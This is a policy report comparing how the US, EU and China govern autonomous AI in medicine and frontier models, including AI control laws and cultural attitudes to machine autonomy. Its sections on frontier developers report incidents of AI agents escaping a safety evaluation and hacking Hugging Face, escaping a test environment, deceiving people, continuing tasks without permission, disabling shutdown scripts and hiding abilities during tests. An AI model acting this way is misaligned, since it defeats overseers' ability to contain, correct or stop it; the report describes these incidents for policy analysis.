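Online shops mostly decide for themselves whether to admit an AI agent, but in medicine the law usually decides, because most countries reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed professionals. This makes medicine a good test of whether a country is permissive or strict in general. The United States and China both let driverless taxis carry passengers, while European governments argue over whether Tesla drivers may take their hands off the wheel. If broad national attitudes to machines explain this difference, American and Chinese patients should also get more decisions from software alone than European patients do.

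### Advice and unsupervised results

Most medical AI advises a clinician. It may circle a suspicious shadow on an X-ray, but a radiologist looks at the image and signs the report. A few products give results that no clinician has to check. The best-known are IDx-DR, an American test for diabetic eye disease, and ChestLink, a European product that reports on chest X-rays. The US state of Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions without a clinician's review.

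All three systems are meant to act alone only when they find nothing wrong, so the main danger is that they miss a problem and no doctor reviews the case. IDx-DR refers patients with signs of disease to an eye doctor, ChestLink leaves possibly abnormal X-rays to a radiologist, and Utah's software passes doubtful renewals to a physician.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) permitted the sale of IDx-DR on 11 April 2018. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at a family doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes and upload the pictures. Within minutes the software recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in twelve months. No specialist has to review the result (Jones Day, *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device*, 2018). The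 FDA permits its use only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy (FDA, *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, 2018).

The trial behind the decision tested the software on more than 900 adults in primary care offices. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software caught 87.3% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others (its specificity). At the rate of disease seen in the trial, about 240 of every 1,000 patients tested would have the disease, and the software would miss about 30 of them. It would also send about 80 people to a specialist unnecessarily.

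Thirty missed cases is a lot, but relying on patients to see an eye doctor may be worse. An FDA official quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* said about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. If that held for these 240 patients, about 120 would go a year without an eye exam.

A later randomised trial supports the argument about access. Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to the AI test at their clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The trial did not test whether the additional examinations prevented vision loss.

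IDx-DR used the FDA's De Novo route, which is for devices of low to moderate risk that have no equivalent on sale. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* explains that makers of later products of the same type can use an easier route, 510(k), by showing that their product is equivalent to an existing one. Two competitors, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, followed in 2020 and 2022. IDx is now called Digital Diagnostics, and IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore.

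### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the report when a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal. In March 2022 Oxipit announced that ChestLink had a CE mark, which shows that a product complies with EU law. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes, so an independent assessor had to examine it. In the announcement, reprinted in DOTmed's *Oxipit awarded CE mark for first autonomous AI medical imaging application* (2022), Oxipit calls ChestLink the first approved imaging AI to diagnose by itself, although IDx-DR had done so four years earlier.

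HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement* describes how a hospital introduces the software in three stages: an audit of the hospital's old images, a period in which radiologists and Oxipit's medical staff validate the reports, and then unsupervised use. Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots, with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. Fischer's (2022) *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink* reports that the company expected the software to take over 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

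*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 99.1% of the abnormal images, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72%. It achieved this by being so cautious that it cleared 120 of the 429 normal images. It could therefore have reported 7.8% of all the X-rays without a radiologist, about half the low end of Oxipit's forecast. It would probably save more work in clinics with healthier patients.

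A CE mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink, but the mark doesn't determine whether a hospital may use the software without a radiologist. EU radiation law makes a practitioner clinically responsible for every medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. National law determines who counts as a practitioner. A doctor may therefore be held responsible for a report that no doctor has read. The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

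ChestLink is still on the market. The Swedish imaging company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, and AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* confirms that the product holds its certificate.

### Utah's prescription pilots

A 2024 law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend state rules for an individual company, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot, and in January 2026 the chatbot began handling prescription renewals.

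A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national prescription database and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illnesses. It then decides whether to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The published agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), lists 192 permitted drugs. The office later removed two, one of them a treatment for irregular heartbeats.

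Doctors' oversight is to decrease in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review them afterwards. In phase three, doctors check a monthly sample of 5% to 10% of renewals. The agreement originally ended phase one after 250 patients. Under the revised terms in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs moves to the next phase separately, after 250 prescriptions and only if the office agrees.

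Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The software was preparing renewals for a doctor to sign, although newspapers presented it as replacing the doctor. The agreement's initial term ended in October 2026, though the law allows one-year extensions.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72. The reviewing physician agreed with about 66 of these and wanted more information on the rest. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases, and neither doctor would have renewed about two of them on the information the software had gathered. The software referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered about nine of these referrals overcautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, but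 the office has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

A sample of 250 prescriptions can't rule out rare but serious errors. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, there would be a 78% chance that the sample included no such case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents in its update about three months after the launch, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

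On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that they had heard about it only after it began. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every decision. That is a good defence of phase one, but it does not apply to the later phases.

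In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's software issue initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot covers only creams and gels for adults without severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician must approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, the software will prescribe by itself and a physician will review its decisions daily. The software can choose only from treatments the programme has approved in advance.

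A state can waive its own rules but not federal law. The law professor Sara Gerke asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets anything but a licensed human prescribe these drugs. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency intends to take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI count as a prescriber if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it.

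### China's ban on automatic prescriptions

China's February 2022 national rules on online medical care forbid AI software from replacing the doctor and ban automatically generated prescriptions. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally. The rules also limit online care to follow-up visits for common and chronic illnesses. Utah's renewal pilot serves largely the same kind of patients, so the two governments have made opposite choices about nearly the same task.

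The ban was partly a response to how companies sold drugs online. A Chinese newspaper reported in June 2022 that some services let customers choose a drug first and then provided a matching prescription, sometimes with the help of AI. A seller that profits from each packet has an incentive to approve every request, and software can approve thousands an hour. Beijing's health authorities drafted local rules in 2023 that banned AI prescriptions, supplying medicine before a prescription exists, and compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes (Liang, 2023, *Beijing to ban AI generated online medical prescriptions*). Doctronic, by contrast, sends a renewal to whichever pharmacy the patient chooses.

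China nonetheless supports medical AI that assists doctors. A November 2025 national plan aims for AI to assist in nearly all primary care by 2030, and for most larger hospitals to use it to help read scans. In August 2020 the Chinese device regulator approved two products that detect diabetic retinopathy, as IDx-DR does, but only as aids to a qualified doctor. The May 2026 policy on AI agents did not lift the prescription ban.

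### Who pays and who is liable

American clinics can charge for an eye test that AI reads without supervision. The test has had its own billing code since 2021, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, has paid a national rate of around $45 for it since 2022. This lets family doctors earn income from an examination that an eye specialist would otherwise be paid for.

Chinese hospitals have less to gain from AI that reads scans. Under national pricing guidance from November 2024, they may not charge extra for a scan because AI helped to read it, so the software has to cover its cost by saving staff time. It saves less time if a doctor must still sign every report. European hospitals that are short of radiologists have a stronger reason to want a product like ChestLink, which removes some images from the radiologist's list entirely.

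Review by a doctor is expensive compared with what the Utah companies charge. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on each prescription, each review costs $5, slightly more than the monthly fee. If physicians check only one prescription in ten, the average cost falls to 50 cents per prescription. The companies therefore have a strong incentive to reach the later phases.

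Shortages of doctors strengthen the case for autonomy but don't determine whether governments allow it. In its proposal, Doctronic noted that 24 of Utah's 29 counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area. Rural China has shortages too, but the government there wants AI to help local doctors make decisions. Doctors also have an economic interest in the dispute. The Cicero Institute, a think tank whose model bills would license AI medical services, attributes much of the opposition to fears about jobs.

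When software only advises, the doctor who signs the report is usually held responsible for a mistake. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that makers of autonomous systems should accept liability when those systems fail. The maker of IDx-DR does so and carries malpractice insurance. In Utah, each prescription has a licensed physician's name on it, the company must have insurance or cover the losses itself, and patients keep their right to sue.

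The office assures the public in its FAQ that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched", but in the Doctronic agreement the state promises not to discipline a physician who relies on the software only as the named prescriber and has no contact with the patient. In phase three, that physician's name could appear on thousands of renewals that she had never read. She would have even less to do than the bank employee who clicks "confirm" on every refused loan, because she wouldn't have to confirm the renewals.

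### Should a doctor check every decision?

The best argument for keeping a doctor involved is that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug, as the American College of Physicians points out. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's licensing board, gives the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. Doctronic's software asks about new symptoms, but it depends on patients to recognise and report them. The College adds that high agreement between software and reviewers does not by itself prove that the software is safe to use alone.

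Utah replies that critics compare the software with an ideal doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that clinics often process renewals in a queue, where a covering clinician approves them with little individual review, though it concedes that precise national data are limited. If this description is accurate, a patient who answers eight sets of questions from a chatbot may get a more careful check than one whose doctor approves forty refills between appointments.

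Whether a doctor should check the AI's decision probably depends on the task. ChestLink's Danish results suggest that adding a person may make decisions about clearly normal X-rays worse, as it did in some of the pooled experiments on human-AI combinations. A missed retinopathy can still be found at next year's test, but a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed within the 90 days of the prescription, so the case for having a doctor approve the renewal beforehand is stronger. Utah could use its 190-drug list to make this distinction, and letting each group of drugs advance separately is a step in that direction.

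### Where the expected ranking reverses

| Task | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry passengers without a driver | Allowed in some states | German law allows it in approved areas | Allowed in some cities |
| Screen for diabetic eye disease | Software alone since 2018 | CE-marked products; practice varies by country | Software advises a doctor |
| Report a normal chest X-ray | No comparable product authorised when ChestLink got its CE mark | ChestLink alone since 2022, subject to national law | A doctor signs |
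| Renew a prescription | Utah pilot, with a doctor's approval in phase one | A health professional prescribes | A doctor prescribes |

The expected ranking holds for the United States on eye disease and prescriptions but reverses on chest X-rays, where Europe authorised an unsupervised product before the United States did. China's position changes most between sectors. It allows driverless taxis in its largest cities but bans automatic renewal of prescriptions for blood-pressure tablets, and a general Chinese attitude to machines can't explain both.

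American states also disagree. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care. Less than three months later Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic. Utah has since approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew psychiatric prescriptions. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, according to Perrone.

Regulators have mostly started with narrow, repetitive decisions, so the kind of task explains part of the pattern. But it can't explain why Utah and China treat repeat prescriptions so differently. Law is the direct cause of that difference, and the way companies earned money from prescriptions helps explain why China's law is so strict.

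## Frontier developers in the United States and China

Utah can cancel a company's waiver and a hospital can switch off its X-ray software because each knows which product is involved and who runs it. But most AI agents depend on another company's general-purpose model. How the developer distributes that model partly determines who can stop or correct it.

The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are mainly American and Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly sell access to models that they run themselves. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai publish many of theirs for anyone to download, which means giving up control of them. Bradford's regulatory models would suggest the reverse, since China's government is the one that most wants control.

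### Hosted models and open weights

When a company's invoice agent uses a hosted model to read bills, it sends each bill to the developer's servers and receives an answer. The developer can search this traffic for signs of misuse, close an account, correct a fault for every customer overnight or withdraw the model.

With open weights, a company downloads the model's parameters and runs them on its own computers. The developer never sees the company's computing bills and can't update or recall its copy. Anyone with the file can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* therefore proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which Z.ai's GLM-5.2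 was a few months behind the leading American models in ability but much further behind in safety.

Open weights shift some control from the developer to the invoice company. The company can keep its bills private and test one fixed version for months, and no supplier can switch the model off. This weakens oversight by the developer and can strengthen oversight by a competent user, but it also gives incompetent or malicious users the same freedom.

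Hosting also offers no protection against a model that misbehaves before anyone has bought it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a site that distributes AI models. The Chinese news site The Paper (2026), in *智能体“越狱”，风险如何防范？*, cites an independent investigation that found about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Hugging Face then analysed the intrusion with the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 because the more restricted American models were less useful, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A month later another Chinese open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

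### Why Chinese companies publish weights and American ones use them

Publishing a model's weights reduces the number of chips its developer needs. A company that hosts its model must supply the computing for every request, so serving ten times as many users takes roughly ten times as many chips. When it publishes the weights, users and cloud companies supply the chips instead. American export controls make this reduction more valuable in China, where, according to Forkast, Nvidia's market share had fallen to zero by May 2026.

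Chinese developers use a range of strategies to earn money, and the long-term viability of these strategies is uncertain, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. Alibaba, for example, sells cloud computing to companies that run its Qwen models. Z.ai's prospectus for its Hong Kong listing showed revenue of 312 million yuan (about $43 million) in 2024, roughly 85% of it from installing models on customers' own systems.

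Competition also affects whether developers release their models openly. Baidu's chief executive used to argue that closed models were better, but the company openly released its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's open model became a worldwide success. No Chinese rule required the change. ByteDance, whose Doubao app already had a very large audience, kept its main models closed.

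The Chinese government also benefits from open weights. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, argues that they help China cope with export bans, support its chip industry and spread its technical standards in developing countries. Tech Policy Press infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. This is evidence that officials allowed the releases, but it doesn't show that they directed them.

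American companies use these models because they are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users. The chairs called the trend a security risk and recommended keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work. A company that runs a downloaded copy does not have to send its data to China, but it can't easily rule out a fault or back door built into the model during training.

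### California, New York, the EU and China

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists its four main duties. A developer must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The full set applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

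The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But SB 53 does not require the company to keep a person in charge of anything or to be able to shut a model down. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a full shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened SB 53 as well.

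*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) explains that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to escape its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

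*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends the law's basic approach, which lets companies design their own safeguards because they hold most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The report accepts that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

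New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has also passed a law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three.

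The EU's duties on general-purpose models go further. They have applied since August 2025, and the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules did not affect them. Every provider must document its model and have a copyright policy. If a model has "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

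China's binding rules focus more on AI services offered to the public than on the models themselves. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The accompanying standard calls for at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, such as subversive content, discrimination and false information, and for acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. The 31 risks do not include a model resisting control. The measures also exempt models that a company uses only internally, which is where the American incidents began.

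| Place | Before release | After an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
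| EU, systemic-risk models | Document and test the model, reduce its risks | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| China, public services | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator | Stop illegal content, correct the model and report | Set by other laws; the regulator can suspend the service |

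Europe's largest fine, 3% of annual revenue, would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. That is 600 times California's $1 million fine for a single violation. The European Commission can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

The thresholds also favour developers with little money or few chips. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of text fragments in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion fragments, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models are probably larger, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.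 But Z.ai's 2024 revenue was also less than a tenth of California's revenue limit, so a law that does not mention nationality can still apply mostly to American companies.

### What Framework 3.0 says about loss of control

Chinese officials have addressed loss of control mainly through guidance. On 14 September 2026, the cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the direction of the internet regulator (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

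The 2024 version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* stated that a future AI system might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script after a user told them to stop, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. It concludes that such behaviour challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt AI and the validity of safety tests. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control.

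The framework calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always" under human control. President Xi Jinping had used nearly the same words in July. But the framework also makes innovation its first priority. It criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and developers can't repair every copy.

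The framework is not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. An official quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) describes a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. This is quite close to California's approach, except that California requires publication by law. Another official acknowledges that China still lacks regular professional testing of safeguards and for back doors in open-source components.

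Chinese experts disagree about how urgent the risk of losing control of AI is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarises a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. The think tank's report appeared before the incidents of 2026.

### What the developer indices measure

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 prominent agents. It records 45 facts about each as of the end of 2025, drawn from public documents and correspondence with developers. The researchers found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no testing by outsiders for 23. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework (20%), compared with 15 of the other 25 (60%). The Chinese sample is so small that one more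 published framework would have doubled its percentage.

The researchers found no documented way to stop agents made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the American companies HubSpot and IBM, or the German company n8n. This is the finding most relevant to human oversight, and it doesn't follow nationality. It measures only documentation, since an agent may have a stop button that its manual doesn't mention.

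The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public material and a survey of the companies. Scores are on the US grade-point scale, where an A is about 4 and an F is 0.

| Company | Country | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.67 |
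| OpenAI | US | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | US | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | China | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | US | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | China | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.98 |

The five American companies scored 1.87 on average and the three Chinese companies 1.04, a difference of 0.83. Two of the American companies, Anthropic and Meta, differed by 1.57, almost twice as much. Z.ai, a Chinese company, scored slightly higher than Meta. No company received better than a D for preparing for the extreme risks of much more capable AI.

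These scores favor companies that disclose information publicly, which puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage if they report to regulators privately. A high score also doesn't prove that a company can control its agents. OpenAI had the second-highest score seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Companies' promises are even weaker evidence. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, compares these with the commitments that mostly Western companies made in Seoul that May. It finds considerable overlap, for example on testing models for dangerous behaviour and disclosing their limits. But the Seoul text also asks companies to set limits on the risks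 they would accept and to stop if they cannot stay within them, and the Chinese text has no equivalent. The study compares only what companies promised, so it can't show whether they kept their word.

Testing the models themselves avoids some of these problems. Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, runs such tests and publishes the results. Its *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, several models had crossed a key risk threshold.

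### OpenAI's pause and the dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most advanced models. An internal research model had used a flaw in its training environment to communicate with an outside chatbot. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Paper, OpenAI also abandoned its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because the model deceived people more than its predecessor did and continued tasks without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October and reports that a central system can now halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

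No AI law required the pause. Like Waymo's decision to stop driving on freeways in states that had not banned it, the pause shows that a company can tighten its own oversight after a visible failure. But the pause lasted only eleven days, and the company decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

American developers disagree publicly about how far control should pass to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured giving up human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving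 a car.

Amodei's distinction is useful because a person can favour giving AI wide autonomy in paying invoices and none in making laws. But all three companies sell agents that act without a person approving each step, so readers can learn little about how the products work from the leaders' public statements. The companies also compete for staff, customers and political goodwill, which gives each a reason to present itself as the defender of human control.

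Developers have also had trouble checking one another. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

### The Pentagon as a customer

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted fewer restrictions on AI than its supplier, Anthropic, although governments are usually the ones demanding oversight. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose.

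The department argued that the law and elected officials should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he did not reject autonomous weapons in principle. American policy on these weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target. The phrase "any lawful purpose" could therefore have covered the use Anthropic wanted to exclude.

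Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted all lawful uses but claimed that the contract's wording and its own control of the cloud systems running the models would preserve similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

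The government used its power as a buyer to seek more autonomy for AI, without passing any rule. This was easier because the department could replace its supplier with a competitor that was willing to sell.

The dispute could arise only because Anthropic controlled access to its model. Meta's licence for its open Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers linked to the army had used one to build a military tool. Meta could object, but it had no way to switch the tool off.

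### Revenue, chips, competition and the state

Revenue and competition explain the choice between hosted and open models better than nationality does. Companies with many paying customers tend to keep their model weights private, while challengers publish theirs to gain users. Meta published Llama while trying to catch up with OpenAI, then kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025, when Chinese open models were gaining popularity with developers, but kept its best models closed.

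A shortage of chips adds to the pressure on Chinese companies. It can't fully explain why companies publish their models, because Meta had more chips than almost any other company when it published Llama.

State direction explains less than one might expect. The Chinese government allowed the open releases, although it could have stopped them through its control over companies. In September 2026, neither government wanted to slow development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) recounts that Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, which Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed as "fearmongering". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. After their summit that month, the two governments agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but not to slow down. *China's Answer to AI Safety* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes China's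 alternative as tighter control over what AI systems may do while development continues.

Chinese policy may become stricter as the models improve. The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" of open models, with controls that depend on the risk. China then introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn, but Concordia AI concluded in October that they did not mean the end of open weights. Chinese developers have also become more careful. Moonshot restricted Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release gives outsiders time to find faults while the developer can still correct them.

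## Public attitudes, usage records and the claim of a cultural divide

The seven cases so far concern what governments required and what companies sold. The cultural explanation starts from what people want, so testing it requires experiments, opinion surveys and records of how people use AI. This evidence shows many differences between countries, but only some are between East and West, and few concern control.

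### How culture could work through law and markets

A commercial motive can itself have a cultural cause. A software maker may add an approval screen because customers ask for one, but the customers may want it because of how they think about people and machines. The engineers who design the product and the officials who regulate it probably grew up with the same ideas, so culture could affect both products and laws without anyone mentioning it.

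This version of the explanation requires national averages to differ in the direction the theory predicts, even after researchers adjust for age, income and experience with AI. People within a country can still disagree. One well-known study reports such a difference in how much people want to control AI.

### What Chinese and American respondents wanted from an ideal AI

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) draws on cultural psychology's distinction between "independent" and "interdependent" models of the self. People with an independent model see themselves as separate individuals who act on their surroundings. People with an interdependent model see themselves as connected to their surroundings, which also act on them. Earlier research associates the independent model mainly with European Americans, the interdependent model with Chinese people, and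 a mixture of the two with African Americans. The theory predicts that European Americans will want AI to be a tool they control, and that Chinese people will be more willing to let it influence them.

In a pilot study to test the starting premise, 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese participants chose among seven pictures. Arrows of different sizes in each picture showed how much a person influences the environment and how much the environment influences the person. On a scale where 7 meant the person has by far the stronger influence, European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

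The main study surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese participants, recruited through online survey platforms. Each participant read about one imaginary future AI, such as one that manages a home, helps a team or monitors endangered species. They rated how important it is for people to control what that AI does and to feel connected to it, answering one question for each rating. Finally, they chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with "little autonomy" or one with autonomy.

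| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control, 1 to 5 | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection, 1 to 5 | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Chose an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Chose an AI with feelings | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Chose an AI that interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese respondents cared less about controlling AI and more about feeling connected to it, though their average score for control was still well above the middle of the scale.

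The three results differ a lot in strength. Group membership accounted for 33% of the variation in the nine choices combined and 17% in the importance of connection, but only 5% in the importance of control, the result most relevant to human oversight. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen European American would rate control higher than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

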